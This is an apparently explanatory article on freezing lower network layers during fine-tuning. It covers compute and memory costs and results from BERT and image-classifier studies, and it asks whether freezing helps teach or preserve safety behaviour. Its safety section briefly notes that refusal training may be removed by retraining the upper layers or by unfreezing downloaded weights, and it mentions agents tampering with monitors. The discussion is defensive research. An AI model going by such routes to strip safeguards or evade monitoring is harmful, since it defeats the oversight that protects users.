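# Freezing the lower layers of a pretrained model during fine-tuning, and what it means for safety training

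## What freezing layers means and what safety fine-tuning trains

Freezing part of a neural network means holding that part's weights fixed while training changes the rest. Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. Engineers mostly freeze weights during fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a general-purpose model to a particular job. A large language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, and fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights. Fine-tuning takes less computation when some of those weights are frozen, and freezing them may also prevent damage to what the model learned in pretraining.

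People usually freeze the layers nearest the input. *What Would Elsa Do?* (Lee, Tang and Lin, 2019) found that training only about the top quarter of the layers in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the late 2010s, kept 90% of the quality of full fine-tuning on most tasks. Those tasks were small by present standards, such as labelling a film review as positive or negative. The result may not carry over to safety fine-tuning, which has the harder aim of producing a model that behaves well while writing at length and using tools.

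### Hidden states, gradients and frozen weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be thousands long. The vectors then pass up through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (weights), has 32 layers, numbered here from 0 at the input to 31 at the output.

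Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as contributions to a running sum. Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The hidden state after layer 15 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 0 to 15 have added. Every layer above a low layer can use what it added, unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

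This upward movement through the layers is called the forward pass. During training, the software then compares the model's output with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number, called the loss. It calculates how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. These rates of change are called gradients, and the procedure for finding them is called backpropagation. Backpropagation works from the top layer down because the gradient for each layer depends on the gradient for the layer above it.

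The rule is short enough to write down. Take one weight matrix W, which turns an input x into an output y = Wx. The backward pass arrives from above with ȳ, the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and two multiplications follow:

- x̄ = Wᵀȳ, the gradient for the input, which goes down to the next layer;
- W̄ = ȳxᵀ, the gradient for the weights, which tells the optimiser (the algorithm that makes the updates) how to change W.

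In *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System*, Boughammoura (2026) derives the same rule for a stack of layers, with one more factor for the nonlinear function between matrices.

PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for a widely used training library, defines frozen parameters as those that do not compute gradients. The backward pass therefore skips the second multiplication for a frozen matrix. It still needs the first if there are trainable weights further down, because the error signal has to reach them. If everything below the matrix is frozen too, the backward pass can stop there.

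The choice of which layers to freeze affects the model's behaviour as well as the resources needed for training. Suppose an engineer freezes the token embeddings and layers 0 to 15. For any given text, the hidden states after layer 15 are the same as before fine-tuning, so any new behaviour must come from changes in how layers 16 to 31 process them. If the engineer freezes layers 16 to 31 instead, those layers keep their weights but receive different hidden states from the retrained layers below, so they may produce quite different outputs.

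### What a freeze saves

The forward multiplication and the two backward ones each take the same amount of compute. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts N² multiply-and-add operations for each when W has N rows and N columns. If one forward pass through the whole model takes 1 unit of compute, full training takes 3. The table gives the compute for other arrangements, along with the memory for an 8-billion-parameter model, assuming for simplicity that all the parameters sit in the layers and divide evenly between the halves.

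| Arrangement | Forward pass | Gradients passed down | Gradients for weights | Total | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train every layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 128 GB |
| Freeze the bottom half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 72 GB |
| Freeze the top half | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 72 GB |

Freezing the bottom half of the layers saves a third of the computation. Freezing the top half saves only a sixth, because gradients must still pass through the frozen layers to reach the trainable ones below them. Neither reduces the computation in the forward pass. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) point out in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* that freezing alone therefore can't cut the computation by a factor of three or more, however few layers remain trainable.

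Timings on real hardware roughly match the count. Training only the top 3 of BERT's 12 layers takes 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 units, half the total for training every layer. Liu, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2021), in *AutoFreeze*, found that this halved training time on a paraphrase-detection task, though accuracy fell from 87% to 76.5%. (Their own system chooses which layers to freeze during training.) They also write that freezing higher layers before lower ones gives no speed-up, whereas the table shows a one-sixth saving. Either way, freezing saves the most when it starts from the input.

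The memory column follows the convention in *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019). With Adam, a standard optimiser, each trainable parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. Eight billion trainable parameters therefore need 128 GB. Freezing any half of them reduces this to 64 + 8 = 72 GB.

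*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure, but *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to 7 by compressing the optimiser's records. At 7 bytes, full training of the same model takes 56 GB and half-frozen training takes 36 GB. Freezing then saves 20 GB, compared with 56 GB at 16 bytes, so more memory-efficient optimisers weaken the memory argument for freezing.

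The largest omission from the memory sum is activations, the intermediate results that the software stores during the forward pass for use in the backward pass. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the weights, gradients and optimiser records at 24 GB and the activations, at a typical batch size, at about 60 GB. Recomputing most activations instead of storing them cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds roughly a third more computation. Freezing the bottom half again saves more than freezing the top half. Frozen bottom layers need no backward pass, so they have no activations to store for it, whereas frozen upper layers must still store whatever is needed to pass gradients down to the layers being trained. The computation sum omits the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which Thinking Machines warn could be significant for long texts.

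A further saving in computation is possible only when the frozen layers form a prefix. Their output for a given text never changes, so an engineer can compute it once, store it on disk and reuse it in every later pass over the data. Chen and colleagues did this with a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model, training only the last layer. The stored outputs for 75,000 examples took up 337 GiB. This method requires a fixed set of training texts, so it doesn't work when the model generates its own training text during training.

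Freezing layers also changes the best learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's step at each update. In models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trainable layers when the optimiser keeps a precise master copy of the weights, and to the square root of that number when it does not. Freezing half the layers therefore multiplies the best rate by about 2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Researchers who compare frozen and unfrozen training at the same rate may blame freezing for poor results caused by a badly chosen rate.

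### Training methods, and how LoRA differs from a freeze

Freezing layers limits which weights fine-tuning can change. The training method determines how the unfrozen weights change, and most safety fine-tuning uses one or more of three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers to example requests, token by token. For safety, the examples might pair a request for a nerve-agent recipe with a refusal and a question about household bleach with a helpful reply.

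Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer, r is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model. The loss is −log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)]), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant, often 0.1. The loss falls as r(preferred) increases relative to r(rejected). Computing r requires an extra forward pass through the starting model, which the table does not include.

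In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but for safety the score more often comes from another model that judges the reply. Freezing helps less here because writing answers takes forward passes through every layer, including the frozen ones, and the text keeps changing, so the frozen layers' outputs can't be computed once and reused throughout training.

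Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can be combined with any of these methods. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a LoRA pair of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) has 131,072. Training updates only B and A. The original weights stay fixed at every depth, but adding γBA still changes what each layer with a LoRA pair computes, so LoRA is not equivalent to freezing those layers.

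Using LoRA in every layer is nearly the opposite of freezing the lower layers, because hidden states can start to change at layer 0 and no part of the network is sure to compute what it computed before. LoRA restricts how a layer can change, while freezing by depth restricts which layers can change. Thinking Machines put LoRA at slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full training, about the same as freezing the bottom half. LoRA needs much less memory. At rank 256, LoRA on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B adds 0.7 billion trainable numbers, which makes about 27 GB in total by the 16-byte convention. But the backward pass must still run through the full depth of the network with its activations stored, a requirement that *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) aims to remove. Engineers can also combine the two restrictions by adding LoRA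 only to the upper layers, as Chen and colleagues did in some of their runs.

A small update can still change every layer. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the smallest possible. They recommend applying LoRA to all layers, though, and their result doesn't show whether the top half alone would have been enough.

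### What safety fine-tuning is for

The best-known aim of safety fine-tuning is to make a model refuse requests for help with things like a bioweapon or a phishing campaign, while still answering harmless questions that resemble them. Much of the research relies on the refusal rate because refusals are easy to count.

Developers also want models to be honest, which includes admitting uncertainty and not reporting a failed test as passed. As models increasingly work as agents, running commands and sending messages over many steps, developers want them to stay within their permissions, ignore instructions planted in a web page, and leave monitoring systems alone. A model often settles whether to refuse within the first few words of its reply, but an agent's misconduct may be one bad action in the middle of a long, otherwise legitimate task, with no single request to decline. A training setup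 that produces reliable refusals may do little to make a model honest or prevent misconduct when it works as an agent.

Freezing can be used to teach a model safe behaviour or to preserve behaviour it already has, and the two uses have different tests for success. In the first case, a developer has a model that lacks some safety behaviour, freezes its lower layers, and trains the others on safety data. This works if the model learns the behaviour, shows it on requests outside the training set, and remains useful. In the second case, the model already behaves safely and someone wants to train it again, perhaps on a company's customer-service records or on data chosen to strip the safeguards out. Freezing works here if the safe behaviour survives the new training.

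A model that can learn a behaviour with its lower layers frozen will not necessarily keep that behaviour if the same layers are frozen during later training. Success in teaching may even make preservation less likely, because if training the upper layers alone is enough to teach refusal, further training of those layers may well be enough to remove it. Freezing the lower layers would then offer little protection. The developer who teaches a behaviour chooses which layers to freeze, but whoever runs the later training decides whether to freeze them again. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can enforce a freeze on its customers, but anyone who downloads the weights can unfreeze them.

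Researchers hold three main views on what to expect. On the general-features view, lower layers do work that almost every task needs, such as recognising words and grammar, so engineers can freeze them with little loss in performance, in safety training as in any other fine-tuning. On the task-dependence view, the best layers to train depend on how the new task differs from the old one. Chen and colleagues found a hint of support for this when they fine-tuned the 32-layer model Mistral-7B on coding problems, training either the top layers, the bottom layers or a random scattering of the same number. The top layers, which take the least compute to train, generally ended with the worst training loss, and the scattered layers with the best. On the small-change view, safety training alters very little of the model, perhaps little more than how strongly it responds along a single refusal direction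 in its hidden states. If so, developers should be able to teach refusal with many different choices of frozen layers, and an attacker should be able to remove it with a small change to whatever layers remain trainable.

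## The case that lower layers are general and can be locked

The general-features view comes from work on image classifiers. By 2014 researchers had noticed that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn the same kind of first layer, across many datasets and training objectives. Its filters respond to edges at particular angles and to blobs of colour. The last layer is specific to its task, because each output stands for one class, such as "lynx" or "school bus". Somewhere in between, the features must change from general to specific. If that happens late, an engineer can freeze most of a trained network and retrain only the top layers.

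### Copying layers between image classifiers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested where in a network features change from general to task-specific. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images in each, and trained one eight-layer network on each half. Then, for every n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random starting weights. If the new network classifies B's images as well as one trained wholly on B, the copied features are general enough for B.

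As a control, the researchers copied the first n layers of network B, froze them, and retrained the upper layers on the same task. Performance did not drop with one or two copied layers, but it did with three to six, and most at four and five. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the drop to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training in ways that the upper layers could not rediscover while the lower ones stayed fixed. The drop disappeared when the researchers let the copied layers train as well.

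This control made it possible to separate two causes of performance loss in the transfer from A to B. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. With three to five copied layers, most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation, which has nothing to do with how general the features are. Features too specific to A became the main cause only with six or seven copied layers.

Transferring frozen upper layers reduced accuracy more when the two tasks were less alike. A random split leaves six or seven kinds of cat in each half, so a network trained on A has already learned a good deal about B. To reduce this overlap as far as they could, Yosinski and colleagues also split the classes into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones. With seven layers frozen, accuracy fell by 25% between these halves, compared with 8% between the random ones.

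Broken co-adaptation is probably a smaller problem when engineers fine-tune language models than it was for Yosinski and colleagues, who started their upper layers from random weights. An engineer who freezes layers 0 to 15 of a 32-layer model starts with upper layers that were trained together with the frozen ones.

One of their results counts against locking, though. The best networks in the study were those that began with layers copied from A and then trained every layer on B. They beat networks trained only on B by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. The copied layers were a good starting point, and the network still did better when they could change. (Each network took nine and a half days to train on the hardware of the time, so there are only a few runs behind each of these figures.)

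### Unfreezing from the top down

Howard and Ruder (2018) applied the idea to language in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. At the time, fine-tuning a whole language model on a small labelled dataset tended to erase what it had learned in pretraining, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Their model was a three-layer recurrent network, a design that reads text one word at a time and that transformers have since replaced. They pretrained it on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, then turned it into a classifier using two techniques that treat layers differently by depth.

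In gradual unfreezing, only the last layer trains during the first pass over the data. The next layer down joins it for the second pass, and so on until every layer is training. The other technique sets each layer's learning rate to that of the layer above divided by 2.6, so two layers below the top, the rate is about 15% of the top layer's. In a 32-layer model, this rule would give the bottom layer less than a trillionth of the top layer's rate, which amounts to freezing it, though Howard and Ruder did not propose the rule for very deep models.

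The table gives their error rates, in per cent, for sorting film reviews by sentiment (IMDb), questions by type (TREC-6) and news stories by topic (AG).

| How they trained the classifier | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network from scratch, no pretraining | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| All layers at once | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
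| Gradual unfreezing, depth-dependent rates and a rate schedule | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Training only the last layer did worse than training from scratch on two of the three datasets. Gradual unfreezing alone matched ordinary full fine-tuning on those two datasets and helped a little on IMDb. Most of the further gain seems to come from the schedule, which raises the learning rate briefly at the start and then lowers it slowly. Adding only the schedule to gradual unfreezing brought the errors down to 5.04, 6.02 and 5.35.

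Howard and Ruder's results therefore support changing the lower layers late and gently, but they don't support locking those layers permanently, because every layer is training by the end of the procedure.

### How many layers BERT needs

Lee and colleagues tested permanent locking. They used BERT and RoBERTa, each in a 12-layer and a 24-layer version, on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of short-text problems. They froze the embeddings and the bottom half of the layers, trained the rest, and then extended the frozen prefix one layer at a time until only the output layer could learn. Each score is an average over five runs. These are the results for the 12-layer BERT:

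| Task | All layers trained | Top 3 trained | Output layer only | Share of full score kept with top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (rate how similar two sentences are) | 88.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 99% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 92.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 | 98% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 91.4 | 89.5 | 74.5 | 98% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 | 97% |
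| QQP (are two questions the same?) | 87.9 | 85.3 | 72.0 | 97% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 90.3 | 85.4 | 81.5 | 95% |
| RTE (as MNLI, with less data) | 67.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 | 92% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 81% |

Lee and colleagues measured how many layers had to be trained for a model to keep at least 90% of the score it reached with every layer trained. Among the 12-layer models, BERT needed three and RoBERTa needed five. Among the 24-layer models, BERT needed six and RoBERTa needed seven, or roughly a quarter of the layers. On SST-2, the two large models improved slightly when 12 to 16 layers were frozen, perhaps because they had more capacity than the task needed. With half its layers trained, every model came close to its full score.

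They may have slightly overstated how much freezing hurts performance, because they tuned the learning rate for full training and reused it for every frozen version.

CoLA was the exception, and Lee and colleagues left it out when they applied the 90% test. It isn't clear that grammar was the cause. RoBERTa kept 99% of its CoLA score with five of 12 layers training and 92% with seven of 24, so the drop was mostly in BERT. The scoring also matters, because guessing scores zero on CoLA's correlation measure but about 50 on a yes-or-no task scored by accuracy, such as RTE. BERT's lead over guessing on RTE fell from 17.6 points to 12.3, a 30% loss, which is larger than its 19% loss on CoLA.

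Liu and colleagues froze the same nine layers of the same model and found a different exception. The model kept 91% of its full score on CoLA but only 88% on MRPC (the fall in accuracy described earlier). Lee and colleagues had scored MRPC by F1, which combines the share of claimed paraphrases that are real with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds. About two-thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that has learned nothing and always answers "paraphrase" gets an F1 of about 80, just short of the 81.3 needed to keep 90% of BERT's full score.

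Elsewhere, fixed freezing reduced accuracy less. On IMDb, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by between 0.5% and 1.7%, depending on how many layers they froze. With an image classifier, it fell by 1.1% when they trained half the layers and by about 10% when they trained only the last layer.

Their system, AutoFreeze, starts by training every layer. At regular intervals, it measures how much the size of each layer's gradient has changed since the last check. It freezes a layer once all the layers below are frozen and its gradient is among the half changing least. This brought MRPC and CoLA back to 99% of their full fine-tuning scores, though on SST-2 it did hardly better than a fixed freeze. Liu and colleagues chose this design after comparing each layer during training with its final state and finding that the bottom five came close to that state within the first pass over the data.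 So these layers seem to change during fine-tuning but finish early. Freezing them from the first step prevents this short adjustment, which matters on some tasks.

Locking every layer is much worse. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) froze all of BERT's layers and trained only two new layers on top, one more than they gave the unfrozen model. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 54.5% on MNLI and from 94.8% to 78.4% on SST-2. The STS-B score fell from 88.8 to 19.7 and the CoLA score from 53.1 to zero. The size of the drop evidently depends on the setup, since Lee and colleagues still got 78.1 on STS-B with BERT's layers frozen, though only 20.0 with RoBERTa's. But scores fell on every task in both studies, and the average in Lee and colleagues' experiments was 64% of the full score. BERT's top layers had specialised in filling in missing words, its pretraining task, and at least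 some of them apparently need retraining for other tasks.

### Where fine-tuning changes BERT

If only the top few layers need training, ordinary fine-tuning should leave the lower ones mostly unchanged. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) checked this on MNLI, SQuAD (answering questions about a passage), and dependency parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which).

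One study compared the hidden states of BERT before and after fine-tuning. It took 5,000 tokens, calculated how similar each token's vector was to every other's in each model, and measured the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that the tokens are arranged in the same way in both models. Comparing the vectors number by number would be misleading, because a layer can rotate all its vectors together without losing information.

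For all three tasks, the layers nearest the input barely changed. The MNLI model still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original in its second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model matched the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model began to differ as early as layers 4 and 5.

Merchant and colleagues point out that gradients may weaken as they pass down through the network, so the top layers could change most simply because they are nearest the loss. This pattern therefore doesn't prove that the lower layers can be locked. To test that, they froze the model from the bottom up, adding more layers each time. Performance on MNLI held up until the freeze reached the last two layers. Performance on SQuAD fell once three or fewer layers could train, and parsing deteriorated faster than either. The layers that needed to stay trainable were roughly those that changed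 most in ordinary fine-tuning.

Parsing is the hardest of the three tasks to reconcile with the general-features view. Earlier studies had shown that a simple classifier could read much of a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's hidden states before any fine-tuning. This suggested that parsing would need the least retraining, but it needed the most. So even when a frozen layer already holds the relevant information, the layers above may not be able to make full use of it. The same caution applies to safety, where a simple classifier may be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the hidden states of a model that hasn't yet been trained to refuse.

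Fine-tuning also removed little of the linguistic information BERT had learned. Merchant and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers could still identify parts of speech, the roles of words and similar properties from the fine-tuned models. Most scores fell by 0.5 to 2 points, about as much as they varied between training runs. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) also found that fine-tuning pushed examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved the original arrangement of examples in the model's hidden states.

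Merchant and colleagues also found that the hidden states of the MNLI and SQuAD models stayed much closer to the original BERT's on ordinary Wikipedia sentences than on text like the fine-tuning data. A model may therefore learn a new behaviour on the kind of input it was fine-tuned on and process other input much as it did before.

### Distorted features and shifted data

In the work described so far, the best result of freezing is usually only a small loss in performance. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found a case where freezing clearly improves performance. They took pretrained image networks, added a new final layer, and compared training the whole network with training only that new layer. They tested each model on images like those in its training set and on images that differed systematically.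 For example, they trained one model on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings.

| Method | Similar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Train everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the new final layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the new layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full training scored about two points higher than training only the final layer on familiar images, but about seven points lower on images that differed from the training data. The gap was largest for the model trained on sketches, which scored 55.5% on other kinds of pictures after full training and 79.7% with everything but the final layer frozen. Full training still did better when the shift was tiny, scoring 92.3% against 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set built to resemble the training data as closely as possible.

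Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a simple model that has one layer of features and one output layer. In a small example, the input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained layer computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is the right feature, and a new output weight v multiplies the result. In every training example, x₂ is zero.

If only v can change, training brings it to 1, and the model is right on every input. If all three numbers can change and v starts at 0, small training steps raise v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model is still right on all the training data, but b₂ is still 1 because its gradient is proportional to x₂, which was always zero. For x₂, the model therefore outputs 0.79 of the correct value. Training has changed the features only in the directions that the data covers, so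 no single output weight is correct for both the changed and unchanged features.

Stopping training early doesn't solve this. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, which is normally not allowed, full training still trailed, 61.3% to 67.1%. A good starting value for the output layer does help. In the example, if v starts at 1, the error is zero from the start and nothing needs to change. The two-stage method in the last row of the table is based on this idea. Like Howard and Ruder's method, it freezes the lower layers for a while and then unfreezes them. In one of their datasets it changed the features about 20 times less than full training did, and on average it gave the best accuracy on both kinds of image.

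Kumar and colleagues' argument for freezing applies only partly to safety training. It is relevant because safety-trained models routinely receive data that differs from their training examples. Those examples may be mostly plain requests in English, while users write in other languages or disguise what they want. But the distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theory comes from a new output layer with random or zero starting weights. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model to refuse usually adds no such layer, because the model's final matrix is already trained. The argument fits better when someone turns a language model into a classifier of harmful text, which needs a new output layer.

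### What counted as keeping performance

More recent language models provide similar evidence. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Semantic-Aware Layer-Freezing Approach to Computation-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, fine-tuned six models from the Qwen2, Gemma2 and Llama-3 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In five of the six, LoRA on the upper half of the layers beat LoRA on all of them. For Llama-3-8B, the average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 for the upper half and 0.30 for all layers.

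Gaps that large suggest something went wrong in the full-depth runs. On one task with eight possible labels, both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B scored 0.03 with LoRA in every layer, well below what random guessing should give. Gu and colleagues think that, at a fixed learning rate, training all layers updates the lower ones too much, which fits Chen and colleagues' results on learning rates. The full-depth Llama run did not collapse on a five-way sentiment task, where it scored 0.40 against 0.34 for the half-depth run. The comparison shows that freezing can reduce the harm from a badly chosen learning rate, but it is weaker evidence about whether the lower layers had anything to learn.

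Although these models can write at length, Gu and colleagues tested them only on classification, by checking whether the next token was the right label. Nearly all the evidence for locking comes from tests like this, in which a model is given a short text or a picture and picks one answer from a short list, and its score is averaged over the whole test set. Lee and colleagues' standard for success was 90% of that score.

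This standard is sensible for sorting film reviews, though even there it can hide a sizeable rise in errors. When Lee and colleagues froze nine layers of BERT, its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.7% to 90.8%. The model kept 98% of its score but made about a quarter more mistakes.

The same standard would be far too loose for safety. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests when all its layers are trained. A version with frozen layers that kept 90% of that score would refuse 89.9%, so it would answer about one harmful request in ten instead of one in a thousand.

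A test set the size of TREC-6, which has 500 questions, can't rule out rare failures. A perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6%, and at that rate a service that received 100,000 harmful requests a day would answer 600 of them. The TREC-6 questions also weren't written to make a particular model fail, whereas someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request until the model gives one.

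## The case that the layers to train depend on the task

Some of the freezing results didn't fit a simple rule based on depth. For example, parsing needed more of BERT's layers to stay trainable than question answering did. The task-dependence view predicts such exceptions, because the layers poorly suited to a new task may be at the bottom, in the middle or at the top.

### Matching the layers to the change in the data

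Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this on image classifiers. (They are a different group from Lee, Tang and Lin, who froze BERT's layers.) They trained each network on a large set of images, then fine-tuned it on a few hundred to a few thousand labelled images that differed from the first set in a known way. Each network had three or four blocks of layers and a final layer. In surgical fine-tuning, they trained one of these parts and froze the rest.

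There were three kinds of difference between the original and new data. In the first, blur, noise or snow altered the images. In the second, the classes stayed the same but had different members, so "vegetables" might include different vegetables. In the third, the images stayed the same but their relation to the labels changed. CIFAR-Flip, for example, reverses the numbering of ten classes, so class 0 becomes class 9. In CelebA, the task is to say whether a person is blond, and hair colour correlates with gender in the original data but not in the new data.

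The table gives accuracy on the new data, in per cent.

| Dataset | What changed | Before adapting | All layers trained | Best single part trained | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Image quality | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First block |
| ImageNet-C | Image quality | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First block |
| Living-17 | Members of each class | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle block |
| Entity-30 | Members of each class | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle block |
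| CIFAR-Flip | Labels | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Final layer |
| Waterbirds | Link between background and label | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Final layer |
| CelebA | Link between gender and label | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Final layer |

In CIFAR-Flip, the network already separates the ten classes, so fine-tuning only has to reorder the ten rows of its final matrix. Training every layer on a small dataset also lets the lower layers fit incidental details of the training images, which reduces accuracy on new ones.

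Lee and colleagues make the argument precise with a two-layer network that computes vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer's matrix, v holds the output weights, and φ sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a corruption turns every input x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Retraining only v may not be enough. If B uses only the first of two pixels and the corruption swaps them, the information B used is now in the second pixel, and no choice of v can recover it.

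Now suppose the inputs stay the same and every correct output changes sign. Replacing v with −v solves the problem, but retraining B may not. For example, in a network with one hidden unit and v = 1, the output is never negative, whatever B is.

They also prove that when there are few new examples, training both layers can do worse than training only the first. The output weights shift to fit those examples and then no longer match the features in directions the examples don't cover. The same failure occurred in Kumar and colleagues' small example, where the output weight settled at 0.79 instead of 1.

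In a more direct test, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights in one part of a trained network, then retrained either a single part or the whole network. With noise in the first block, retraining that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining only the final layer. The retrained part didn't always have to be the damaged one, though. When the noise was in the final layer, retraining the block below it worked just as well as retraining the final layer itself (92.0% against 91.8%). But when the noise was in that block, retraining the final layer restored accuracy to only 62.0%.

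These comparisons are fairer than most in this field because Lee and colleagues tried at least three learning rates for each arrangement. But the advantage of freezing shrank on corrupted images as the number of new examples grew, and it also shrank in large vision transformers trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. On satellite photographs, the largest of these transformers scored 50.3% before adapting, 52.9% after training all layers and 52.4% after training only the last three blocks. A smaller transformer scored 46.1% on the same photographs with some layers frozen and 29.2% with all layers training, but the gap was this large only because full training was unstable and left the model worse than before.

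Schedules that unfreeze layers in order of depth did no better overall than training the full model. Unfreezing from the bottom up did better than unfreezing from the top down on CIFAR-C (80.5% vs. 78.8%) but worse on CelebA (71.9% vs. 78.5%). The most reliable method was to train each part of the model separately and keep the version that did best on held-out examples, which takes one training run per part.

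A method that takes less compute sets each layer's learning rate by the size of its gradient relative to its weights. It matched or beat fine-tuning every layer on all seven datasets, but on CIFAR-Flip it reached only 87.7%, compared with 93.8% from training just the final layer. Another automatic method, which froze layers with noisy gradients, scored 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

The same scheme may apply to safety training. A model that recognises a request for a nerve-agent recipe but answers it anyway needs to learn a different response, which resembles a change of labels. Failing to recognise the same request in a rare language or a cipher is closer to a change of input. If the comparison holds, training the upper layers should be enough in the first case, but training the lower layers may matter in the second. A real safety dataset probably contains both cases. It may also be large enough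 that freezing layers does not improve accuracy, since freezing helped in these experiments because there was little data.

### Where fine-tuning changes a language model

A language task is harder to label "input-level" than a blurred photograph, so researchers have looked for signs inside the model. An obvious one is how much each layer changes in ordinary fine-tuning. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured this in 240 training runs on 15 models, from BERT-base to models of 6.9 billion parameters, including two non-transformers, Mamba and RWKV.

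For each run, Billa passed 290 short texts through the model before and after training and recorded the average hidden state for each text at seven depths, from 10% of the way up to the last layer. The two sets of vectors at a given depth were centred, scaled to the same overall size and rotated into the closest possible alignment. The distance that remains is 0 if the sets match and √2, about 1.41, if they are essentially unrelated. A straight line through the seven distances then summarises the run:

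change = slope × depth + constant,

where depth runs from 0 to 1. A positive slope means that change tends to grow towards the output. When BERT-base trained further on filling in missing words, the distances rose from 0.066 near the input to 0.330 at the last layer, and the slope was 0.265.

The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 main runs under standard training and close to zero in the other. In 38 of the runs, Billa froze the bottom half of the layers, and in another 38 the learning rate fell by 5% with each layer down from the top. Both methods favour change near the output, which contributed to the positive slopes, but the pattern also held without them, in 113 of the remaining 114 runs.

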